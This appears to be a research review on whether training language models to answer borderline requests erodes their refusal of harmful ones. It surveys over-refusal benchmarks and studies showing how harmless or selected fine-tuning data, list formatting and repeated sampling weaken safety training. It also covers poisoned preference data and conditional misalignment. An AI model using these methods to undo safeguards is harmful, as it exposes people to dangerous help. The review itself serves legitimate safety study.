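# Does training a language model to answer borderline requests make it answer harmful ones?

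## What is a borderline request, and what would it mean for compliance to spread?

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, because a language model without safeguards will readily follow malicious instructions. This training tends to make models also refuse requests that almost anyone would want them to answer. Developers then train the models further on helpful replies to such requests. The worry is that this second round of training could undo part of the first, so that a model taught to answer borderline requests also becomes more willing to answer clearly harmful ones.

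### Two kinds of borderline request

A borderline request lies near the line between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. A pseudo-harmful request only looks borderline. It is harmless, but its wording or topic resembles something harmful, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such requests, written by hand and sorted by what makes them seem harmful, such as a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), a figure of speech, violence in a video game, or a grim historical event.

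A dual-use request, by contrast, is one whose answer serves legitimate users but could also help someone do harm. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from OpenAI in which a small shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The owner has good reason to ask, but a shoplifter could use the same answer.

A model should always answer a pseudo-harmful request, such as one about how to stop a program, because an honest reply hurts no one. For a dual-use request, the right answer depends on how much detail the reply gives and on what the user has said. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's rules, which allow a broad overview of common car-theft methods but nothing more specific. If the user states an intention to do harm, the rules require the model to refuse even general information. The wording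 of a request is a poor guide to the right answer. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one with slightly more suspicious phrasing.

So training a model to answer pseudo-harmful requests corrects an error, while training it to answer dual-use requests changes what information it provides. The dual-use training seems more likely to make the model comply with harmful requests too, but this is a guess that needs to be tested.

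### How models learn to refuse, and why they refuse too much

A chat model starts as a network that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it to follow instructions and respect limits. In supervised fine-tuning they show it example requests with the replies it should give, refusals included. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change Δθ to the model's weights θ that minimises

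Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where uᵢ is a user's request, sᵢ the standing instructions that come before it (the system prompt) and aᵢ the target reply. In words, training makes the target replies more probable.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats the choice between the two as a classification problem. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward model or other grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores approximate human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers combine these methods. OpenAI, for example, trained o3 with a supervised stage and then a reinforcement stage. Researchers with less hardware often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes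 the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Over-refusal, when a model refuses requests it should answer, can be explained by patterns in the training data. Harmful training requests tend to share a vocabulary, and the target replies tend to open with the same apology. A model can fit these examples by linking the words to the apology, largely ignoring what the user wants. Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting. They found that Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of their 250 safe requests and partly refused another 21.6%.

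Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the explanation directly. They took language models with no earlier instruction training and fine-tuned each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety replies. Some replies gave a refusal statement followed by a reason, and others gave only the reason. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe requests when trained on replies with the refusal statement and 71% when trained on replies without it. Its compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench, a common test set, stayed at 2%. Kim and Kim call safety comparable, which is a fair summary, although compliance rose by three to six percentage points in three of the four comparisons across two models and two harmful test sets.

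Refusal can also spread well beyond the requests a model was trained to refuse. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, without including any harmless examples. Refusal of the target requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe replies on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, while refusal of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. These results make it reasonable to ask whether compliance spreads too, although the two may not behave alike.

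### The question in exact terms

A policy defines a set H of harmful requests that a model should refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues write the ideal refusal behaviour as T(x) = 1 for a request x inside H and T(x) = 0 for a request outside it. A trained model only approximates this with a refusal probability B(x) between 0 and 1, because models sample their replies and may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. The refusal boundary is the line, in the space of possible requests, where the model switches from answering to refusing. A request's margin is how far it lies on the refused side of that line, and so how much pressure the refusal can withstand.

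Refusal-to-compliance training trains a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Here those are borderline requests outside H, and B falls on them by design. The question is what happens to B inside H, on harmful requests that never appeared in the training data. A fall there is transfer, which means that a change learned on the training requests shows up on others. The fine-tuning formula does not determine whether this happens, because its sum runs over the training examples alone, and many settings of the weights can fit those examples yet produce quite different responses to harmful requests.

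There are three possible outcomes:

- The change stays local. B falls on the training requests and others like them, and hardly moves inside H.
- Refusal falls everywhere. The model becomes more willing in general, and B drops inside H as well as outside it.
- The boundary becomes sharper. B falls outside H and holds or rises inside it, so that the model tells the two sides apart better than before.

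A local result can mean that the training did very little. The model may have learned to rely on a surface feature of the training inputs, which lets it fit the data without changing its refusals more widely. If every training request followed one template, for example, the model could learn to answer requests in that template but still refuse a programmer who asks in different words how to kill a process. Researchers therefore need to test the model on new borderline requests as well as new harmful ones. If they test only harmful requests, they can't tell this failure from training that taught the model to answer borderline requests in general and still refuse harmful ones.

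*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats over-refusal and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) as two errors at a single boundary between the requests a model refuses and those it answers. In over-refusal a harmless request is on the refused side, and in a jailbreak a harmful request is on the answered side. On this view, moving the whole boundary towards the harmful requests means the model refuses fewer harmless requests but answers more harmful ones, while reshaping it between neighbouring requests can reduce both errors. Which of these happens depends partly on the model's internals, such as whether borderline and harmful requests share a refusal direction (a direction in the model's activations along which refused and answered requests differ).

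Real results can fall between the three outcomes. López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of political requests that share a topic and differ only in intent, then measured refusal on 1,539 held-out requests from each side. After they added such pairs to the training data, refusal of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusal of harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model mostly got better at distinguishing the two, but it also complied with slightly more harmful requests. The added data also included harmful requests with refusals, so we can infer little from this result about the effect of training on borderline requests alone.

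The contents of H depend on the policy, because a civics tutor and a general assistant may need different lines inside the same topic. A set of requests is also too coarse for dual-use cases, where the harm depends on the reply. A model that starts answering the shop owner in general terms has done what its developers wanted. If it also starts supplying a working plan for theft, harm has increased, but B is the same in both cases because it only records refusal.

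### Counting refusals and counting harm

Over-refusal can be measured as the share of answerable requests that a model refuses, but the result depends on how mixed replies are counted. In the XSTest study, Llama 2's over-refusal rate is 38% if only full refusals count and nearly 60% if partial refusals count too. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts mixed replies in a separate class, safe partial compliance, if they engage with the request but leave out the harmful content. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, complied fully with 87.53% of the paper's harmless test requests, and the figure rises to 99.66% when safe partial compliance also counts as success.

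Harmful compliance means giving real help with a request that the model should refuse. Researchers measure it in two main ways. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse. The harm score is a judge model's rating of how harmful each reply is. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 5, and they report both the average and a harmfulness rate, the share of replies that score 5. Two sets of replies can have the same average but different harmfulness rates. Suppose 100 replies all score 1 before training. The average rises to 1.4 whether ten of them rise to 5 or forty rise to 2, but the harmfulness rate is 10% in the first case and zero in the second.

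ASR can be even more misleading, because some papers count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and judged the replies by several methods. For an attack based on translation, a search for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 96.0%, while a judge model that read the content gave 2.7%. They reviewed 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They had no independent labels to show how accurate the content judge was, so 2.7% may not be the true rate either, but the gap shows that the choice of judge can greatly change the reported ASR.

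Human ratings support the same conclusion. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected human labels for 1,361 replies, most of them to jailbreak prompts, and compared automated judges against them on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average. A GPT-4 judge that rates harmfulness overstated it by 0.21, and their own method overstated it by 0.01. Their method gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the reply is. A reply that doesn't refuse can still be useless because it is vague, wrong or incoherent.

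Phrase matching also errs in the other direction, counting a response as a refusal when the model apologises and then helps anyway. On plain requests the errors may be small. Cui and colleagues found that phrase matching differed from GPT-4's verdicts by 2.4% on one model and 1.2% on another. But it becomes unreliable in experiments that change how a model refuses. Kim and Kim's reasons-only models turn down a dangerous request by explaining that it is illegal and dangerous, without using a stock phrase, so a phrase search would count the response as compliance.

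Refusal and harm need separate measurements. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that a harm score cannot detect over-refusal, because a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process and a correct explanation are both harmless.

A single refusal also doesn't prove that B is close to 1. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and 90 tries, this is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without using an attack. Every request drew at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and for half of the requests the content judge counted at least one reply as a success. Training could therefore reduce a margin noticeably while a test with one try per request showed no change.

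### The test sets

The same few collections of prompts recur across the experiments.

- XSTest has the 250 safe requests described above and 200 unsafe ones, which Röttger and colleagues made by changing the safe ones as little as possible.
- OR-Bench has 80,000 machine-written borderline prompts that should be answerable, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a check.
- AdvBench has 520 machine-written harmful prompts, many of them near-duplicates.
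- HarmBench, from *HarmBench* (2024), is a benchmark for attacks and defences with its own classifier for judging replies; it covers areas such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026).
- SORRY-Bench, from Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, and counts a reply as compliance only if its content helps.
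- StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in six categories that the major providers all forbid.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has 262,000 prompts with replies, harmful and harmless, both as direct requests and in jailbreak form. It is a training set that researchers also draw on for tests.

The same result can mean different things on different prompt sets. AdvBench states its harmful requests as blunt commands, probably far inside H for most models, so compliance on it could stay flat even if a model stopped refusing requests close to the boundary. SORRY-Bench includes topics such as legal advice, which some developers allow their models to discuss, so a rise in compliance there may partly reflect a policy choice. OR-Bench estimates that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass its filter are mislabelled and actually toxic. The share could be higher in its hard subset, which consists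 of prompts chosen because several large models refused them.

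## Does fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data weaken refusal?

Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data often weakens refusal, by an amount that depends on the examples and the training settings. If training on arithmetic and shopping lists makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, a similar drop after training on borderline requests may have little to do with learning to comply.

### The 2023 experiments

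Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful replies. They trained each model for one pass through the data. Before and after training, they tested it with the same system prompt on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit.

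Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data removed part of the refusal in two models. Training on Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly raised it a little less, from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. Five passes through just 100 openly harmful examples removed most of the models' refusal, raising the rates to 91.8% and 80.0%.

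The harmfulness rate also depended on the training settings. The Llama runs above used Meta's recommended settings. When Qi and colleagues used a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) and a smaller batch size (the number of examples used for each step), the harmfulness rate generally rose further. They suggest that larger and less stable steps move the model further from its original safety training. More passes through Alpaca did not consistently raise the harmfulness rate, perhaps because an overfitted model gets worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

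Refusal weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories, on both models and all the harmless data sets. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered these topics less well, though they say the pretraining data could also be the cause. In either case, the models were probably already closer to answering these requests before fine-tuning, so the same general disturbance made them answer more of them.

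They offer two explanations for the overall effect. The first is catastrophic forgetting, where training on new data overwrites something the model learned earlier. The second is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, where training on only helpful replies shifts the model towards helping. If forgetting is the cause, borderline data should do about as much damage as any other data that changes the weights by the same amount. Borderline data could do more damage if the cause is a shift towards helping, because they teach the model to help where it used to refuse.

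### Which harmless examples do the most damage?

One way to tell these explanations apart is to find out which examples cause the loss. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, removed entries with malicious or safety-related keywords from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the rest by their resemblance to a few openly harmful examples. They measured resemblance in two ways. The first compares the model's internal activations at the end of each reply. The second compares gradients, which give the direction in which training on an example moves the weights. After one small training step of size η on an example z, the loss on another example z′ falls by about

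η ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩,

where ℓ is the training loss and the brackets denote an inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. A harmless example can therefore make a harmful reply more likely if its gradient happens to line up with that of the harmful reply. The gradient ranking favoured examples that lined up with harmful replies and did not line up with refusals of the same requests.

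He et al. then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on AdvBench. A GPT-3.5 judge scored the replies. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of replies that scored 5, averaged over five runs.

| 100 training examples | ASR after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 0% |
| Alpaca, least harmful by the gradient ranking | 3.8% |
| Alpaca, random | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, requests for lists | 39.4% |
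| Alpaca, random, with replies rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca, maths questions | 56.3% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |
| Alpaca, most harmful by the gradient ranking | 66.5% |
| Alpaca, most similar in activations | 71.0% |

The worst 100 harmless examples did about as much damage as 100 harmful ones, though most were lists or maths questions on subjects unrelated to harm. Reformatting the replies to the same random requests as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the start, raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. This change in layout alone seems unlikely to have taught the model to be more willing to help. He and colleagues suggest that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, so training a model to open with "1." can displace the apology that usually begins a refusal.

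Resemblance to harmful data does not reliably predict which harmless examples weaken refusal, though. When Alpaca examples were ranked by gradient similarity to harmful examples, without taking refusals into account, the least similar did slightly more damage than the most similar (attack success rates of 53.1% and 46.6%). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the examples ranked most similar by activations produced a rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the least similar. Even 100 random GSM8K problems produced 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points across runs.

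Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, tested whether harmless examples alone could weaken refusal. They selected outliers, meaning examples with an unusually strong effect on the model's weights. More than 90% of the examples they first selected had very short answers. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens (words or pieces of words) made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with harmful requests, but its replies were also too short to give much practical help. They then adjusted the selection to stop favouring short answers. Training on 100 examples chosen this way from Alpaca raised the average harm score on Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions from 1.18 to 3.47, close to the 3.55 produced by openly harmful examples. Training on 100 random examples gave a score of 1.13, and training on all of Alpaca gave 1.38. The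 selected examples also weakened refusal in models from other families, which suggests that the vulnerability is not limited to Llama 2.

More recently, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) disputed the idea that unusual examples are needed. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, they compared random examples with examples from the top and bottom of a gradient ranking, and found that all three weakened refusal to a comparable degree. In their worst case, 100 harmless examples raised a model's attack success rate from near zero to 85.7%. This conflicts with Guan and colleagues' test, in which random examples had a tiny effect. The starting models may partly explain the difference. Guo and colleagues' main analysis uses a checkpoint with a comparatively simple safety-training stage, so its refusal may be less robust than that of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which went through several rounds of safety training. If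 so, careful selection may matter most when refusal is fairly robust to begin with.

Guo and colleagues also found that after harmless fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusal still rises through the layers when the model processes a harmful request, but a signal for compliance rises earlier and ends up stronger. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase could cut the attack success rate by 50% with no further training. So the model still has the information it needs to refuse, but the training has disturbed the step that turns that information into a refusal.

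### Similarity to the original safety data

The studies above compare harmless data with harmful data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, instead compared the fine-tuning data with the data that originally taught the model to refuse. They hypothesized that fine-tuning would more easily overwrite refusal learned from examples similar to the fine-tuning task.

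Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own safety-trained models. They taught versions of Llama 2 without safety training to follow instructions and handle harmful prompts safely. For each task they would later fine-tune on, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to it, the same number of least similar ones, and a random set. They trained a separate model on each selection, fine-tuned it on the task, and measured the share of unsafe replies to harmful requests.

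With 5,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe replies about 7% of the time before the later training. After training on Alpaca, it did so 44.67% of the time if the safety data resembled Alpaca and 39.67% if they did not. A later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports the largest such gap on a harmless task for the 13-billion-parameter model after training on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. In that case, 80.33% of replies were unsafe with similar safety data and 70.00% with dissimilar data. The headline claim that low similarity lowers the harm score by up to 10.33% comes from this difference, which is in percentage points.

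That gain is modest compared with the damage that remained. Some of it may not come from the fine-tuning, because the 13-billion-parameter models with similar safety data were already less safe before the later training (16.67% unsafe replies against 10.33%, averaged over four tasks). The order also varied, as the smaller model with 1,000 safety examples did worse on Alpaca after random safety training than after similar safety training. The amount of safety data seems to matter at least as much, since the full set of about 7,700 examples reduced the smaller model's unsafe replies after Alpaca to 32.33%.

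A side experiment by Hsiung and colleagues is perhaps more relevant to borderline data. They grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions. This did 15.7 percentage points more damage than training on the 100 examples that most resembled harmful data. They conclude that uniform training data make the model more likely to fit one narrow pattern and lose some of its earlier training. Developers often generate borderline requests from a few templates, so the data could be uniform in the same way.

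### Do later models hold up better?

Evidence on models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 is mixed. In He and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples led to an ASR of 25.9% in Llama-3-8B and 34.2% in Gemma-7B, compared with 13.0% in Llama-2-7B. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites Li and colleagues, who also found that Alpaca training made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B less safe. But in *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data did only modest damage to safety in their Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models.

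More specialised data can still weaken refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B substantially less safe, although openly harmful data reduced safety more. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B rose whether they were trained on maths, sentiment classification or code.

I would be wary of inferring a trend across model generations from these numbers, because the training recipe alone can make a large difference. Qi et al. and Guan et al. both trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and scored it on the same harmful instructions. The average harm score rose from 1.05 to 1.79 in the first study and from 1.18 to 1.38 in the second. The newer models named here also have eight billion parameters or fewer, so they may be a poor guide to the largest commercial systems.

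### When ordinary data contain harmful examples

A data set that looks ordinary can still directly teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found a case in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model almost never complied with the harmful requests they tested. After DPO on 378,341 preference pairs, it still mostly refused harmful requests on their own, but it complied more often when the user added an innocuous instruction about the form of the reply. On 120 such prompts, with 100 replies to each, the 7-billion-parameter model gave a harmful response 7.63% of the time.

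To trace the behaviour to particular training pairs, Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activations differ between a harmful reply and a harmless one. They measured the same difference between the preferred and rejected replies in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences matched. They then changed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training from the same starting point to test whether those pairs caused the behaviour.

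Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, lowered the harmful response rate to 2.86%, compared with 6.67% for removing 30,000 random pairs. Keeping the top pairs but swapping their preferred and rejected replies lowered the rate to 1.66%. Swapping the replies in random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%, so part of that gain did not depend on which pairs were swapped.

The top-ranked pairs included many harmful requests for which an automated grader had wrongly preferred a reply that complied over one that refused. The model was learning harmful compliance from these examples, so this is not a case of harmless data weakening refusal.

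In the same experiment, DPO had lowered the model's refusal rate on safe XSTest requests from 14.4% to 6.8%. After Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, the model refused 9.2% of the safe requests, and its harmful response rate fell by 63%. This suggests that, at least in this model, most of the reduction in over-refusal did not depend on the data that caused most of the harmful compliance.

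### What carries over to borderline requests?

A chat model would answer most of the requests in Alpaca, Dolly and GSM8K before any further training, so the refusal probability B from the previous section is already close to zero on them. Because there is hardly any refusal to reverse, these experiments can't show that learned compliance spreads from one kind of request to another. They show that training unrelated to refusal can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. The results for numbered lists and very short answers fit this explanation better than the idea that the model has become more compliant.

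Borderline data could still weaken refusal more than ordinary data do. Borderline requests share words and topics with the harmful requests in safety data, and on Hsiung and colleagues' account that similarity could make refusal easier to overwrite. But their measure uses the model's activations at the end of the reply, where a helpful answer about killing a Python process may look quite unlike a refusal to help with a murder, even if both requests use the word "kill". The existing similarity results don't settle whether the similarity between requests matters more than the difference between replies.

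Experiments with harmless data do provide a baseline. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 borderline requests and its attack success rate rises from 1% to 15%. Ordinary instructions might have produced the same rise, particularly if many of the borderline replies are numbered steps, as answers to how-to questions often are. To attribute the rise to learned compliance, the developer would need to train a second copy of the original model on 1,000 requests it already answered, with the same settings and with replies of similar length and layout. The developer would also need to check the borderline set for harmful requests. If 1.8% of the prompts were mislabelled, as OR-Bench estimates for its own data, the set would contain 18 harmful requests. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50.0% with only ten harmful examples, although they trained on nothing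 else.

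## Does training on harmless requests that the model used to refuse spread to harmful ones?

Compliance can spread to harmful requests, at least in small open models. In the safety offset study mentioned above, Wang and colleagues trained three models to answer harmless requests that they had altered to provoke refusals. All three models then gave more harmful replies to requests that were not in the training data. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the training requests were altered, and it was much smaller for the mildest alterations.

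### What the experiment holds fixed

Wang and colleagues took harmless instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca and reworded each one to make the model more likely to refuse it. They trained one copy of the model on the reworded requests with their original answers, and another copy on ordinary Alpaca. In their closest comparisons, both copies learned from the same answers, so features of the answers, such as numbered lists, cannot explain a difference between the copies.

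They hypothesize that harmful data and altered harmless data train the model to make the same switch from refusing to answering, only on different requests. If the model learns this switch generally, it should also answer harmful requests. They call this safety offset learning.

They measured how strongly a model resists a training request in two ways. One is the share of requests that it refuses before training, which they found by searching its replies for refusal phrases. The other is the refusal loss,

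L(r | x) = −log p(r | x),

where x is the request, r is a fixed refusal sentence and p is the probability that the untrained model gives to that sentence. A low loss means that the model is close to refusing, even if the reply it actually writes is an answer.

After training, they tested the models on AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of replies without a refusal phrase. Their harm score is a Gemini 3 Flash judge's average rating on Qi and colleagues' 1-to-5 scale.

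### Trigger words in fixed and scattered positions

In their simplest experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted words that tend to trigger refusals into ordinary requests. They inserted one, two or four words at the start of the request, at the end, or scattered through it, which gave nine versions. For a given number of words, they used the same words in every position. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each version for 300 steps, then tested each copy on the 520 AdvBench prompts.

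Each cell below shows the share of training requests that the model refused before training, then its attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench after training.

| Position of the words | One word | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100%, then 13% | 81%, then 9% | 100%, then 17% |
| End | 72%, then 9% | 64%, then 6% | 94%, then 5% |
| Scattered | 33%, then 11% | 43%, then 32% | 91%, then 69% |

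The clearest comparison is between the version with four words at the end and the version with four words scattered. Before training, the model refused nearly the same share of both sets (94% and 91%), and the answers it learned were identical. After training, the ASR was 5% for one version and 69% for the other.

Wang and colleagues explain this as a shortcut. If the words always come at the end, the model can fit the training data by learning to ignore them there, without changing how it refuses other requests. When the words are scattered, the model can't rely on their position, so it has to make a broader change.

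But removing the shortcut was not enough. With one scattered word, the model refused only a third of the requests before training, and the ASR after training was 11%. Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer occurs only if the training requires a large change from refusing to answering and the model has no shortcut that lets it make that change narrowly.

The grid is better evidence that position matters than that a large change does. Only three cells have scattered words, and in those cells the initial refusal rate rises with the number of words. Going from one scattered word to two raised initial refusal by only 10 percentage points but nearly tripled the ASR. The extra disruption to the sentence could explain some of that increase. Across all nine cells, the rank correlation between initial refusal and later ASR was only 0.10.

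Wang and colleagues trained only one model for each cell of the grid, so the smaller differences may be noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model with different random seeds and found that the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled could range from 73% to 82%. A spread of that size would make most comparisons within the grid unreliable, but not the one between 5% and 69%.

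On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, when the words came at the end, harmful compliance rose early in training but had largely fallen back by step 300. It also fell partway back when the words were scattered, but remained highest in that condition. The model may first become more willing to answer in general and later learn the narrower rule. If so, how far compliance appears to spread depends partly on when training stops.

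### How good is the evidence for a shortcut?

The shortcut explanation fits the grid, but Wang and colleagues inferred it from the results and did not observe the rule inside the model. They looked for a way to tell in advance whether a data set offers a shortcut. One measure they tried was how easily a simple classifier could separate the altered requests from the originals, using the untrained model's activations. The classifier easily detected any inserted string, whether or not its position was fixed, so this measure could not predict which data would transfer.

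A more direct test would move the words to another part of the request after training. A model that had learned to disregard them only at the end should go back to refusing harmless requests when the words appear elsewhere. If it answered those requests and still refused harmful ones, it would have learned something more useful than a rule about position.

The 5% figure could also understate the change, because AdvBench requests don't end with the trigger words. The model may have learned to comply with any request that does, including harmful ones. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives some reason to test this, though it studies a different problem, emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Several common remedies made the models look safe in standard tests, but the same broad misbehaviour returned when a prompt contained certain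 contextual cues.

One of those remedies is inoculation prompting, in which developers add a prompt during training that asks for an unwanted trait, then remove it when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes that this works because the prompt brings the model's existing behavior closer to the training data, so the model has less to learn in general. Fixed trigger words keep the change local in a different way, because the model refuses most of the requests at first and its behavior is far from the training data. In both cases, what the model learns can be tied to the training context.

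*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) looks at which prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back. In two sizes of Qwen2.5 and for two behaviours, the most effective prompts put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the return of the behaviour better than similarity of wording did. The result is a correlation, and the behaviours were not refusals, but it suggests that a test of whether a change is local should include harmful requests in the same form as the training data, as well as plain ones.

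### Rewriting the whole request

Wang and colleagues built their main data set, SafeOff, by rewriting each request in full, rather than inserting words, to make refusal more likely. They made a separate set for each model. The rewritten requests still concern ordinary subjects. Some involve topics that sound sensitive, such as malware or surveillance, while others ask about Abraham Lincoln's election or ask for a film review.

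Harmful examples in the training data are unlikely to explain the results. A safety classifier screened every request and answer and removed about 8.7% of the examples. A second classifier flagged none of the remaining examples, compared with 0.6% of plain Alpaca. Both checks were automatic, so they may have missed a few harmful examples, but a few among 1,000 seem unlikely to produce effects as large as those below.

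The table gives the average harm score on AdvBench after 300 training steps. "Selected Alpaca" means 100 harmless examples chosen by He and colleagues' method for finding data that weaken refusal.

| Model | Plain Alpaca | Selected Alpaca | SafeOff | Explicitly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 1.20 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 1.59 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

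Training on the rewritten requests raised the harm score above the plain Alpaca result on both models, covering about half of the gap between plain Alpaca and harmful data on Llama-3.1-8B and about 30% on Qwen3-4B. The order is the same on the other two test sets. On HarmBench, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.69 after plain Alpaca, 2.78 after SafeOff and 3.46 after harmful data. So the effect extends beyond AdvBench's blunt commands, and it is far larger than the effect of ordinary fine-tuning in this setup.

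The model also kept answering ordinary instructions. On 200 that were not in the training data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.0% before SafeOff training and 3.5% after it. Wang and colleagues measured only refusals and the variety of the replies on these instructions, not the quality of the answers.

One result seems hard to reconcile with the requirement for a large change. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 34.2% of its SafeOff requests, almost the same share as in the grid's version with one scattered word. But training on that version led to an ASR of 11%, while training on SafeOff led to 94%. The two data sets should have had more similar effects if the initial refusal rate were a good measure of the size of the change and neither data set offered a shortcut.

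Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal rate misses part of the change. They compared 658 rewritten requests that the model had not refused with the originals. The average log-probability of the fixed refusal sentence was −24.5 for the originals and −8.4 for the rewrites, a roughly ten-million-fold increase in probability. So the model was much closer to refusing the rewrites than the originals, even though it answered them. This is partly by design, because the researchers built the rewrites to make that sentence more likely. Without the same measurement for the trigger-word data, we can't tell whether closeness to refusal explains the difference. The model may also have learned a narrower rule from the scattered word that had nothing to do with position.

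### Why a 94% attack success rate can mean moderate harm

After a longer run of 1,000 steps on SafeOff, Llama-3.2-3B had an attack success rate of 94% on AdvBench but an average harm score of only 2.47. The success rate can be high while the harm score is low because, under this measure, a vague, irrelevant or incomplete reply counts as a full success.

Before training, nearly every reply scored 1 on the harmfulness scale, which runs from 1 to 5. After training, the scores ranged from 1 to 5, with a substantial share at 5 and an average of 2.47. With that average, at most 37% of replies could have scored 5, and only if all the rest scored 1. If the 6% of replies with a refusal phrase all scored 1, the others averaged about 2.6. The model had stopped refusing most requests, but it often gave less than full help.

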